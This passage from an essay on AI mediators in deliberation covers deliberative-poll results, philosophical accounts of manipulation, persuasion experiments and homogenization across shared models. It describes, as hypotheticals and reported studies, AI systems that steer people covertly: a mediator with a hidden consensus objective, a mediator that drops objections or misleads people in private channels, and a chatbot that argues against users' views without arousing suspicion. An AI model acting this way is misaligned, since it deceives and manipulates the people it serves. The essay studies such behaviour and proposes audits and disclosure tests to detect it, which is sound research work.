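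Repeating the survey may explain much of the slight convergence that Luskin and colleagues found. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.25, the controls' 6.8% fall in variance would lower the standard deviation by about 0.009, compared with the 0.013 fall they measured. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different surveys, and one measured variance within small groups while the other measured it across everyone.

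The clearest effect of deliberation was on opinion mixing. The rank correlation was lower among deliberators than among controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. But the difference was small. In 2022, about 38 of every 100 pairs of people swapped order among deliberators, compared with about 35 among controls. In 2023, the figures were about 34 and 31.

The extra mixing could mean that people reconsidered, as Goyal and colleagues think, or that tired participants answered carelessly. Carelessness seems less likely, because the share of "no opinion" answers among deliberators in 2022 fell from 7.3% to 3.3%, which suggests that people had formed views. But most of them had probably thought little about rules for virtual worlds before, and the results might be different for abortion or immigration.

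### What people said and how groups moved

Goyal and colleagues used a third deliberative poll to study why people change their minds. It was held in 2021 with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and similar institutions. The participants discussed eight proposals, such as a wealth tax and electing the president by national popular vote. This poll had no control group, but the researchers could match its transcripts to the survey answers. Language models scored 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified them, and whether they contained anything new.

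Groups tended to move towards the side that their speakers favoured. The models scored speakers' support for the proposal from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour). Where the average score was one point higher, the group's opinion of the proposal moved up by a further 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The link was stronger where speakers gave better justifications. When justifications scored one point above average on a 5-point scale, the figure was about 2.1 points. Novelty made no detectable difference.

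People may speak in favour of a proposal because they have already come round to it, so the researchers looked separately at participants who said nothing about a given proposal (28% on average). They also moved towards the side the speakers favoured, though by less (1.2 points), and the link was again stronger when the justifications were better.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that facilitators encourage people to give reasons rather than prioritize new information. This advice is sensible, but the evidence that reasons matter more than novelty is weak. The estimate of novelty's effect is so imprecise that the true effect could be almost as large as the one they found for justification. The justification score also measures whether a statement includes "examples or anecdotes", so a moving but misleading story could score as well as a careful argument.

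Even if people change their minds for good reasons, they may not end up closer together. If Iris gives an excellent argument for votes at 16, it may persuade Joan and bring their views closer. But it may persuade only Sue and Pete, who were already closer to Iris, and leave Joan as the only one who disagrees.

### What a trial of an AI mediator should measure

Convergence alone doesn't show whether people deliberated well. The groups in Colorado converged after talking to people who mostly agreed with them, the parties in Dallas converged after hearing both sides, and the control groups in the Meta polls converged without hearing from anyone. In the New Haven poll on tax sharing, people came to see the choice in the same terms, but their views didn't converge.

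The most useful addition to a trial would be a repeat-survey control, a randomly chosen group that answers both questionnaires at the same interval as the mediator's users and does nothing else. Researchers can then subtract this group's change from the change among people who used the mediator. If variance falls from 10 to 9.3 with the mediator and by the same amount without it, the mediator has not reduced disagreement.

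Some trials of AI mediators already partly control for the effect of answering a survey twice. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the group agreement index rose among people who used the machine but barely changed among those who only rated each other's opinions, so repeating the survey is unlikely to explain the rise. But in the study of the reflection chatbot, every group held a discussion, so we can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of answering again.

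With a control group, researchers can also compare rank correlations. They should report variance across all participants as well as within each group, because each group may be agreeing on something different. Final answers should be private, as in a deliberative poll, so that people don't have to defend changing or keeping their view in front of the others. Someone should also read the transcripts to check what reasons people heard.

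The trial should end with another survey of both groups some months later, to see whether opinions have drifted back. Two roommates who agree on quiet hours in September need the agreement to hold in March. Fishkin and colleagues argue that such drift hardly matters for public consultation, because the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. That is fair for a council that has to decide next week.

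## When does a mediator's influence become manipulation?

A trial with a good control group can show that a mediator changed people's positions, but not whether it did so in an acceptable way. Suppose a council sets up an AI mediator for residents who disagree about whether 16-year-olds should be able to vote, and instructs it to bring them as close to consensus as it can. The council doesn't tell the residents about this instruction, and the welcome screen only offers help with "exploring the question". An hour later, Joan has moved from 1 to 4 on the 0-to-10 scale. She may have heard good arguments, or the mediator may have manipulated her.

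### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

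Subliminal advertising is the usual example of influence that bypasses reason. If it worked as people imagine, a message too brief to notice could make somebody buy a Coke without giving them anything to think about. Hardly any everyday manipulation works this way. The target of a guilt trip still thinks, but with more guilt than the situation deserves. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence would be too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

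Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, manipulates by trickery, giving Othello false beliefs, baseless suspicions and a jealousy that doesn't fit the facts. In a 1996 version of this account, Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of three standards: beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation and attention should go to what matters. A manipulator can therefore use only true statements, by dwelling on the ones that matter least.

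People can manipulate others through pressure without tricking them. Suppose a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, still unconvinced, takes it to stay on good terms with him. Nagging and peer pressure work in much the same way. In 2025, Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both get people to make mistakes, trickery by giving them a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure by making them give in against their better judgment.

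Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes decisions, and the person isn't aware of this and couldn't easily find out. People who do discover it feel "played". One of their examples is a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people with suspected depression only at the times of day when they probably feel worst. This can be manipulation even if everything in the advertisements is true.

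This account has trouble explaining the case of a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt others have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed, but the teenager doesn't seem to have tried to hide anything.

### Five features of a mediator that seeks agreement

If manipulation has to bypass reason altogether, the council's mediator isn't manipulative, since Joan reads what it writes and thinks about it. The case against it is stronger on the other accounts. In the table, a feature "passes" an account if it isn't manipulative on that account.

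| Feature | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed objective | Fails if people come to believe that the mediator has no aim of its own | Passes | Fails if it exploits people's trust |
| Selective emphasis | Fails if it draws attention away from what matters | Passes | Fails if it plays on a bias and people can't easily see what is missing |
| Signals of what the majority thinks | Passes if they are true and complete | Fails if the others can see who is holding out | Fails if the mediator times them to make people conform |
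| Private channels | Fails if the mediator misleads people about each other | Passes, and may protect people from the group | Fails if the mediator secretly plays on each person's weak spots |
| Air of neutrality | Fails if the mediator isn't neutral | Passes | Fails if its designers rely on it to avoid scrutiny |

The undisclosed objective matters because if Joan knew that the mediator was seeking consensus, she could discount its suggestions a little, as people do with an estate agent's. Developers' own rules restrict hidden agendas more than open ones. Li and colleagues built a reflection chatbot that had no such agenda. They instructed it not to try to make anyone less extreme, not to invent counterarguments just to challenge people, and not to use emotional pressure. A mediator that has to maximize agreement could hardly follow the first of these instructions.

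Selective emphasis is unavoidable because every summary leaves something out. Some defenders of "nudges", which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, argue that deliberately choosing an influence can't be manipulative if some influence is inevitable. Noggle responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door so that she misses her interview. Similarly, a mediator may have to shorten Joan's opinion, but it can choose whether to keep the sentences that matter most to the question or the ones most likely to bring people together. If it drops her best objection because the objection lowers approval, it fails the trickery test. Letting everyone open the original opinions would make the mediator's choice much less hidden.

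Suppose the mediator tells Joan that four of the five residents accept a draft. Susser and colleagues list such cues among the ways to exploit a bias, in this case the wish to conform. But Joan may want to know the count. The other four residents' judgments are evidence about how many 16-year-olds will vote, though they count for much less on what the country owes 16-year-olds. The message is fair if the mediator reports the count for every draft and mentions that two of the four were lukewarm. It becomes manipulative if the mediator reports only the counts that favour agreement, or tells the whole group that everybody is waiting for Joan.

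Private channels protect Joan from that kind of pressure, because she can reject a draft without four people watching. They also keep her from seeing what the mediator tells the others. The mediator could falsely tell Joan and Iris that the other is close to accepting a trial in local elections. Each would then soften in response to a concession the other never made. A human mediator who meets people separately can do this too, but an AI can do it with a thousand people at once.

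A mediator's apparent neutrality makes all the other features harder to notice. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra calls it both a strength and a risk. People who think an AI's statements are inherently fairer may examine them less critically. He doesn't test this, but he suggests studying whether people judge identical statements differently when they come from a machine. Researchers could give readers a summary with an obvious gap, tell half of them that a person wrote it and the rest that an AI did, and count how many in each group notice the gap.

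*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) reports that people's sense of an AI's neutrality became unstable as its role grew from translating between team members to advising and challenging them. Members of a deadlocked team could dismiss a challenge from the AI because it wouldn't share responsibility for the result. If that is right, people may be least on guard when a mediator is only summarizing, which is also when it has the most freedom to choose what to emphasize.

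### Manipulation that nobody intended

Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intent, which makes it hard to apply to systems that learn from approval. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people's positions moved although nobody had trained the system to move them. If people preferred drafts that exaggerate how much everyone agrees, selecting drafts by approval would favour exaggeration even if nobody intended it.

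Noggle describes several ways to deal with such cases, including denying that a machine without intentions can manipulate at all and dropping the requirement of intent. Michael Klenk's proposal seems the most useful for mediators. On his account, manipulators influence people without caring whether their method shows those people any reasons. So a developer who rewards a mediator for winning approval, without checking how its popular drafts won votes, is at least negligent.

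Calling an influence manipulative also doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Susser and colleagues think manipulation always does some harm to a person's ability to make their own decisions, but that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, can outweigh that harm. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because it includes the many small ways people smooth over awkwardness and misunderstanding. A mediator that softens an insult before passing it on might be manipulating in Cohen's sense, and few people would mind. But if the mediator softens an objection, turning Joan's "never" into "not yet", Iris no longer knows what Joan thinks.

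*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be fully autonomous even while another person manipulates them. On that view, researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces its users' autonomy rather than assume it does.

### How persuasive AI is

The largest experiments on AI persuasion used chatbots told to change people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point.

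One of the methods resembles the Habermas Machine's. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, had the chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. With two open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although the chatbot had not been told to make false claims. Other methods that raised persuasion reduced accuracy more. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

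The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't any more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes more claims also gets more of them wrong. The Habermas Machine selects for endorsement instead of persuasion, so it may not have the same weakness, but its developers would have to fact-check its statements to find out. The Habermas Machine also doesn't need a conversation to influence people. In the persuasion experiments, a single 200-word message moved people 6.1 points, about two thirds as far as a conversation with the same model.

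Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with ordinary campaigning in two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). Chatbots raised support for letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower in-state college fees by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. Telling the models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT much less persuasive.

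AI is also more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of humans, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

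The AI's advantage over the debaters came mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Making 37 claims in 15 minutes is a difficult case for every account of manipulation. Nobody hides anything or applies pressure, and most of the claims may be true. But manipulation differs from giving people reasons they can assess, and hardly anyone can assess that many claims that quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims in a conversation and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A mediator could reduce this problem by writing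 short messages and giving people time to check them.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later. But later fading does little to limit the AI's influence on a vote held the same day as the conversation.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open conversation

These chatbots argued openly. Covert steering is a more obvious worry for a mediator with a hidden objective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested it in more natural conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters from three American states used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some people to a version that spent eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could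 do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

| | Eight weeks of covert hints | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words per conversation that mentioned it | 212 words |

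The change of 1 point is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The covert version had few chances to make its argument, since basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of its users never encountered it. But even among people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets apparently doesn't persuade people much. Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased than the normal chatbot, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

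This is reassuring about general chatbots. A company that quietly told its assistant to promote a policy would probably gain little and might lose customers. It is less reassuring about mediators, because everyone who uses one has come to discuss the disputed question, so the subject always comes up.

Another part of the same study is closer to a mediator's situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favourably or to weigh its pros and cons evenly. The favourable slant moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of hints about basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed, but a slant seems to matter much more when the conversation is certain to be about the subject.

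The contrast between 1 point and 21 also shows that influence can be effective without being manipulative. On the account by Susser and colleagues, the covert hints were manipulative and the open conversation wasn't, yet the open conversation changed far more minds. It did so even though people could tell it was meant to persuade them. They rated it much more likely to be an attempt at persuasion than a chat about autumn was (a difference of 1.55 standard deviations). A rule against only hidden influence wouldn't cover this stronger kind, so an openly persuasive mediator still needs someone to check its facts and its balance.

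Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's writing, which gives outsiders a way to detect it. An auditor could send a mediator the same five opinions many times with the council's instructions, and many times with instructions only to summarize accurately, then compare the summaries. If Joan's objection to lowering the voting age appears in nearly all the plain summaries but few of those written under the council's instructions, the auditor has found the slant without experimenting on residents.

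### DeliberationBench

An audit can find a slant, but it needs a standard for acceptable influence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose the deliberative poll as that standard. People who disagree about which opinions an AI should encourage may still agree that the poll's balanced briefings, discussions with people who think differently, and questions to competing experts are a fair way to change someone's mind. If conversations with an AI change opinions in a similar way, that is some reassurance that the AI's influence is acceptable.

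The benchmark uses four American deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The only instruction to the models discussing policy was to keep their names and makers secret, and they were not asked to persuade or mediate. These conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

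The average change in opinion on a proposal after the AI conversations tended to go in the same direction as the average change in the original poll. This association was statistically significant for proposals on American politics (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01), and it didn't appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models influenced people in much the same way, although people found some of them much less enjoyable or convincing than others. How much users like a mediator is therefore a poor guide to how it changes their opinions.

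The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls, but did not change detectably after the AI conversations (+0.03). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. In an analysis they had planned, the overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than among people who discussed travel (p = 0.07).

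Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation may be that nobody in these conversations met a member of the other party. In a deliberative poll, a Republican hears a Democrat explain why a tax credit mattered to her family, and might think differently about both her and the credit.

A mediator instructed to seek agreement might well narrow the partisan gap. Its results would then look more like those of a deliberative poll than these chatbots' results did, even if it had only hidden the awkward arguments. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge this limitation of their benchmark, since similar changes of opinion don't show that similar processes caused them. They give the example of a model that moves people in the right direction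 with faulty arguments or only one side of the story, and they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark.

A correlation with the polls also doesn't show how large a chatbot's influence is, or whether it adds the same amount of support to every proposal. Suppose a poll changes average support for three proposals by +1, −1 and +0.5. A chatbot that changes it by +3, −3 and +1.5 correlates perfectly with the poll but has three times the influence. The correlation is also perfect for a chatbot that changes it by +2, 0 and +1.5, which is the poll's effect plus one point for every proposal. Anyone who uses the benchmark should therefore also look at the size of each change. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, partly because the AI may sometimes be right. For example, it might give people an important fact that the poll's briefing left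 out.

Deliberative polls go out of date, and someone has to choose what goes into their briefings. The benchmark works best for flagging possible problems. If a mediator moves people in the opposite direction from a good deliberative poll, its developers should find out why. But a mediator that moves people in the same direction could still be manipulating them.

### The disclosure test

A more direct test is to tell people how the mediator influenced them and ask whether they still hold their new view. Suppose Joan learns that the council wanted consensus, that the mediator left out Malik's doubts about turnout, and that it showed her the vote count only when most people had accepted a draft. If she stays at 4 because of what Iris wrote about 16-year-olds paying income tax, the mediator's influence was probably legitimate. If she goes back to 1, the influence probably depended on her not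 knowing these things.

The idea of hidden influence implies that a mediator has to disclose its objective and its method. Susser and colleagues point out that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like anything else. They also warn that notifying people that they are targets isn't enough, because people need to know who is influencing them, how and why. A label saying that an AI wrote the text is therefore too little. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper, researchers also haven't found that such labels make messages less persuasive.

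Asking people how the session felt is not enough. In the charity experiment, people felt that a facilitator had made the discussion more inclusive when there was no measurable gain, which Parisi and colleagues called an "illusion of inclusion".

An experiment could apply the test as follows:

1. People privately rate their positions, use the mediator in groups of five, and rate their positions again.
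2. The researchers randomly choose half the groups for disclosure. These people learn who commissioned the mediator, what its instructions and training reward, how it chose its drafts, what it left out, what it told the others in private (with their permission) and which of its claims were false. The other half read something equally long about how the software stores data.
3. Everyone privately rates their position once more, and again a month later.

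The result is the difference between the two halves. Suppose people move 1 point towards their group on average, and after the last step of the session, 0.9 points remain among those who read about data storage and 0.6 among those who learned about the mediator. Then a third of the change that would otherwise have lasted (0.3 out of 0.9) depended on people not knowing what the mediator was doing.

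Some of the 0.3-point drop might be due to annoyance, since people who discover a hidden objective may reject good arguments along with bad ones. The researchers should run the same experiment with a mediator instructed only to summarize accurately, and give its users an equally detailed account of how it works. If disclosure leads to a 0.1-point drop for that mediator, about 0.2 of the original 0.3 is left to explain. They could also include a mediator that deliberately overstates how many people agree, to check that the test can detect a known deception, as long as they tell everyone the truth at the end.

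The opposite danger is that people will defend a view just because they have already stated it. Joan might stay at 4 out of pride. To check for this, other groups could learn everything about the mediator's objective and method before the session starts. If they move much less than the others, the mediator probably relied on concealment, even if people who found out afterwards stuck to their new positions.

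The experiment would have to be large. If the whole effect of a slant is 0.17 standard deviations, as in the social media test, and disclosure removes half of it, the experiment must detect a difference of about 0.085 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb (16 divided by the square of the difference), that takes about 2,200 people in each half. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce the number, but more people would be needed because members of a group influence each other.

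Disclosure is less useful against pressure. If Sue accepted the statement because four people were waiting for her, she already knows that without a description of the mediator's method. The private rating helps because she can withdraw her support without anybody seeing. In ordinary use, a mediator could give everyone the full disclosure before a private final vote, so Joan and Sue could change their minds while it still made a difference.

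## Do shared mediators make opinions more alike?

A disclosure test can show how a mediator influenced Joan, but not what happens when the same model mediates for thousands of groups. A mediator's slight preference for votes at 16 may matter little in one discussion, but it could matter a great deal if every town in the country used the same mediator before a referendum.

People who worry that shared mediators make opinions more alike may mean any of three effects. The first is convergence, in which members of a group end up closer to each other. The second is that separate groups can drift the same way. Joan's group and one in another town might both become more supportive of votes at 16, although they never met. The third is that people's arguments and wording can become less varied even if their positions stay the same. Joan might still oppose votes at 16, but for the same two reasons,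 and in the same words, as every other opponent in the country.

Members of one group can notice that they have converged, but somebody has to compare many groups to detect a shared drift or a loss of variety among them. *The convergence paradox* makes a similar point about creative work, citing a study in which individual texts became more creative while the whole set became less varied.

### Why a shared tilt grows with scale

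Suppose 100 groups discuss lowering the voting age to 16, each with its own mediator. Each mediator tilts its group's support up or down by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the tilts are independent, they mostly cancel out. The variance of the average tilt is 25/100 = 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5 points. But if one model mediates for all 100 groups and tilts them all by the same random amount, the tilts don't cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average tilt stays at 5 points.

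| Number of groups | Average tilt with independent mediators (standard deviation) | Average tilt with one shared model (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 5 |

It makes no difference to a single group whether its mediator is independent or a model shared with other groups. Across 10,000 groups, the independent mediators would barely change the national result, while the shared model could easily raise support from 48% to 53%.

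Using several models helps only if their tilts differ. If k models each mediate for an equal share of the groups, and the correlation between any two models' tilts is r, the standard deviation of the average tilt is

5 × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

With five models, this is about 2.2 points if there is no correlation and about 4.6 if the correlation is 0.8, which is hardly better than using one model.

A shared tilt doesn't always make opinions more alike. Suppose one group averages 3 on the 0-to-10 scale and another averages 8. A model that pushes both up by half a point shifts opinion across the country but leaves the groups 5 points apart. A model that pulls both a fifth of the way towards 7 moves them to 3.8 and 7.8, which narrows the gap to 4 points and makes opinions more alike. Both effects are worth worrying about.

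### How alike the models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that different models write alike. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto word for word.

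*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores look more dramatic than they are. Answers to two unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request score higher because they share a subject and a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues picked out pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the pairs still typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Part of the effect remained, since pairs in the original data passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

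Neither team compared the models with people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river, but people have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a similar problem with multiple-choice tests. Two models may agree because they share a fault or because the question is easy. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for each question's difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement among 72 models disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models shared would make a question look hard. When they compared only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement,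 and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. A shared fault is therefore hardest to detect when there are no different models to compare, as in a country that uses one mediator.

Mottos and test questions reveal little about politics. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models to write about 212 political issues, using 1,000 templates based on real users' requests. On at least 70% of the issues, each model took the same stance in most of its answers, though that stance was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini leaned clearly for or against on 111 issues. The eight models came from four developers, yet their stances were very similar. On the 20 issues the researchers compared with American public opinion, all eight were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters.

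These models date from late 2024, and a mediator given five people's opinions has less scope to add its own. But if newer models still lean the same way, the correlation in the formula is high, and a government can't remove that lean by contracting with several companies.

### Opinions written with an assistant

A model can influence a deliberation before the mediator reads anything, because people may use a chatbot to write their opening paragraph. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant's suggestions changed both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

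*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. Scientific American reports that participants mostly didn't notice, and that warning them about the bias before or after didn't help.

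*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens, based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. It reports that people often start reading the suggestions before they have worked out what they think, then develop the ideas they find there. They feel in control because they could always change the text.

The researchers in all three experiments deliberately slanted the assistants, so their results show what a slanted assistant can do but don't measure how slanted ordinary ones are. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary assistants in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version of each paragraph, which the person could edit. People edited only 23% of these versions, and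 preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time. A further 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them.

Readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as more alike on 22 of 29 characteristics, including how confident, hopeful and well educated the writer seemed. All three models changed these impressions in the same direction, so switching between them would not have restored the variety. The models changed weak writing most. Apparent confidence rose by about 18 points out of 100 for the least confident-sounding writers and about 3 for the most confident-sounding.

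If Joan and Malik both use an assistant, the mediator may receive two equally confident paragraphs, with no sign that Malik is less certain than Joan and could change his mind. The assistants also made people's political views look 4.5 points more extreme, so opinions seemed further apart even though the writing became more uniform.

The distortion was about half as large when the model rewrote a person's full paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of points. This is a good reason for a mediator to ask people for their own words. Röttger and colleagues found that telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't help. Using a specially trained model to choose among several drafts reduced the distortion, but writers liked the result less.

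Some evidence suggests that chatbots may not make opinions more alike. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider controversial subjects, and most of these people talked with a chatbot that took a position. Their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. An assistant that shifts towards each user's view would leave a country's opinions about as varied as before. A mediator can't do this so easily, because it has to write one statement for people who disagree.

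### What drops out of a summary

Arguments can also disappear when a model summarizes what people wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models for this. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. A smaller model, trained on thousands of human ratings, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

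People who said they were in a minority got lower scores from every summarizing model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. Those opinions scored about 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the rest, compared with a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002 for opinions picked at random.

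The gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). But every model had the same weakness, so if one model leaves out a rare argument, another may too. The two kinds of minority also hardly overlapped. People with unusual arguments often didn't know their arguments were unusual, so they had no particular reason to check whether the summary included them.

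AI mediation doesn't have to eliminate minority views. The Habermas Machine's statements gave minorities more weight after people criticized the first version, though researchers measured which side a statement leaned toward, not how many arguments it kept. A round of criticism may therefore help preserve rare arguments more than a better summarizer would.

Language models also tend to raise different points from people. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments on proposed US regulations written by humans with comments written by language models. Among the humans, companies mostly raised costs, law firms raised the agency's legal authority and unions raised safety, so only the mix of groups covered the full range of concerns. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims but 16% of the humans'. Only 0.8% of the models' claims came from experience. In a debate about the voting age, contributions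 such as a 17-year-old's account of supporting her family without a vote might be missing.

How much a shared mediator reduces variety probably depends on which choices people leave to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that when programmers use AI, the choices they make themselves remain diverse, while those they leave to the AI converge on common defaults. By analogy, a mediator could safely standardize the layout of a statement, but participants should choose which arguments go into it.

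### Common ground or missing perspectives?

A mediator could also add arguments that nobody in the group has raised. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a search for common ground in a pilot with 16 master's students. In groups of four, the students discussed two Dutch climate policies: compulsory energy improvements for homeowners and more wind farms in the North Sea. Each group discussed one policy with an AI facilitator that added arguments and the other with one that sought common ground. Both facilitators ran on the same model and posted a message every three minutes during a 15-minute chat.

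The common-ground facilitator summarized where the group agreed and disagreed and suggested a compromise. The other facilitator had a set of profiles based on a survey of over 12,000 Dutch people. It looked for a kind of person whose view was missing from the chat, introduced that person, and argued for their view with evidence.

With the common-ground facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. This was clearest in a group where three of the four members opposed the policy from the start. With the missing-perspectives facilitator, most groups became more moderate. Students also said it did more to bring in new arguments, but it didn't increase their respect or empathy for people with other opinions.

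Four groups are far too few to settle the question, and the groups' starting views differed between the two conditions. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive. But the result is plausible. If three of four people oppose a policy, an accurate summary of their common ground will consist mostly of objections to it. A mediator that writes such summaries for thousands of like-minded groups could repeat the Colorado pattern on a national scale, increasing agreement within each group while dividing the country further.

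Adding missing perspectives could also make opinions more alike. If the same model uses the same profiles for everyone, every group of opponents might hear the same imaginary supporter make the same case. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which describes an earlier tool of this kind, warns that models often caricature the groups they imitate. It would be safer to pass on a real paragraph from someone in another group, with permission, and choose a different one each time.

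### The same good reasons

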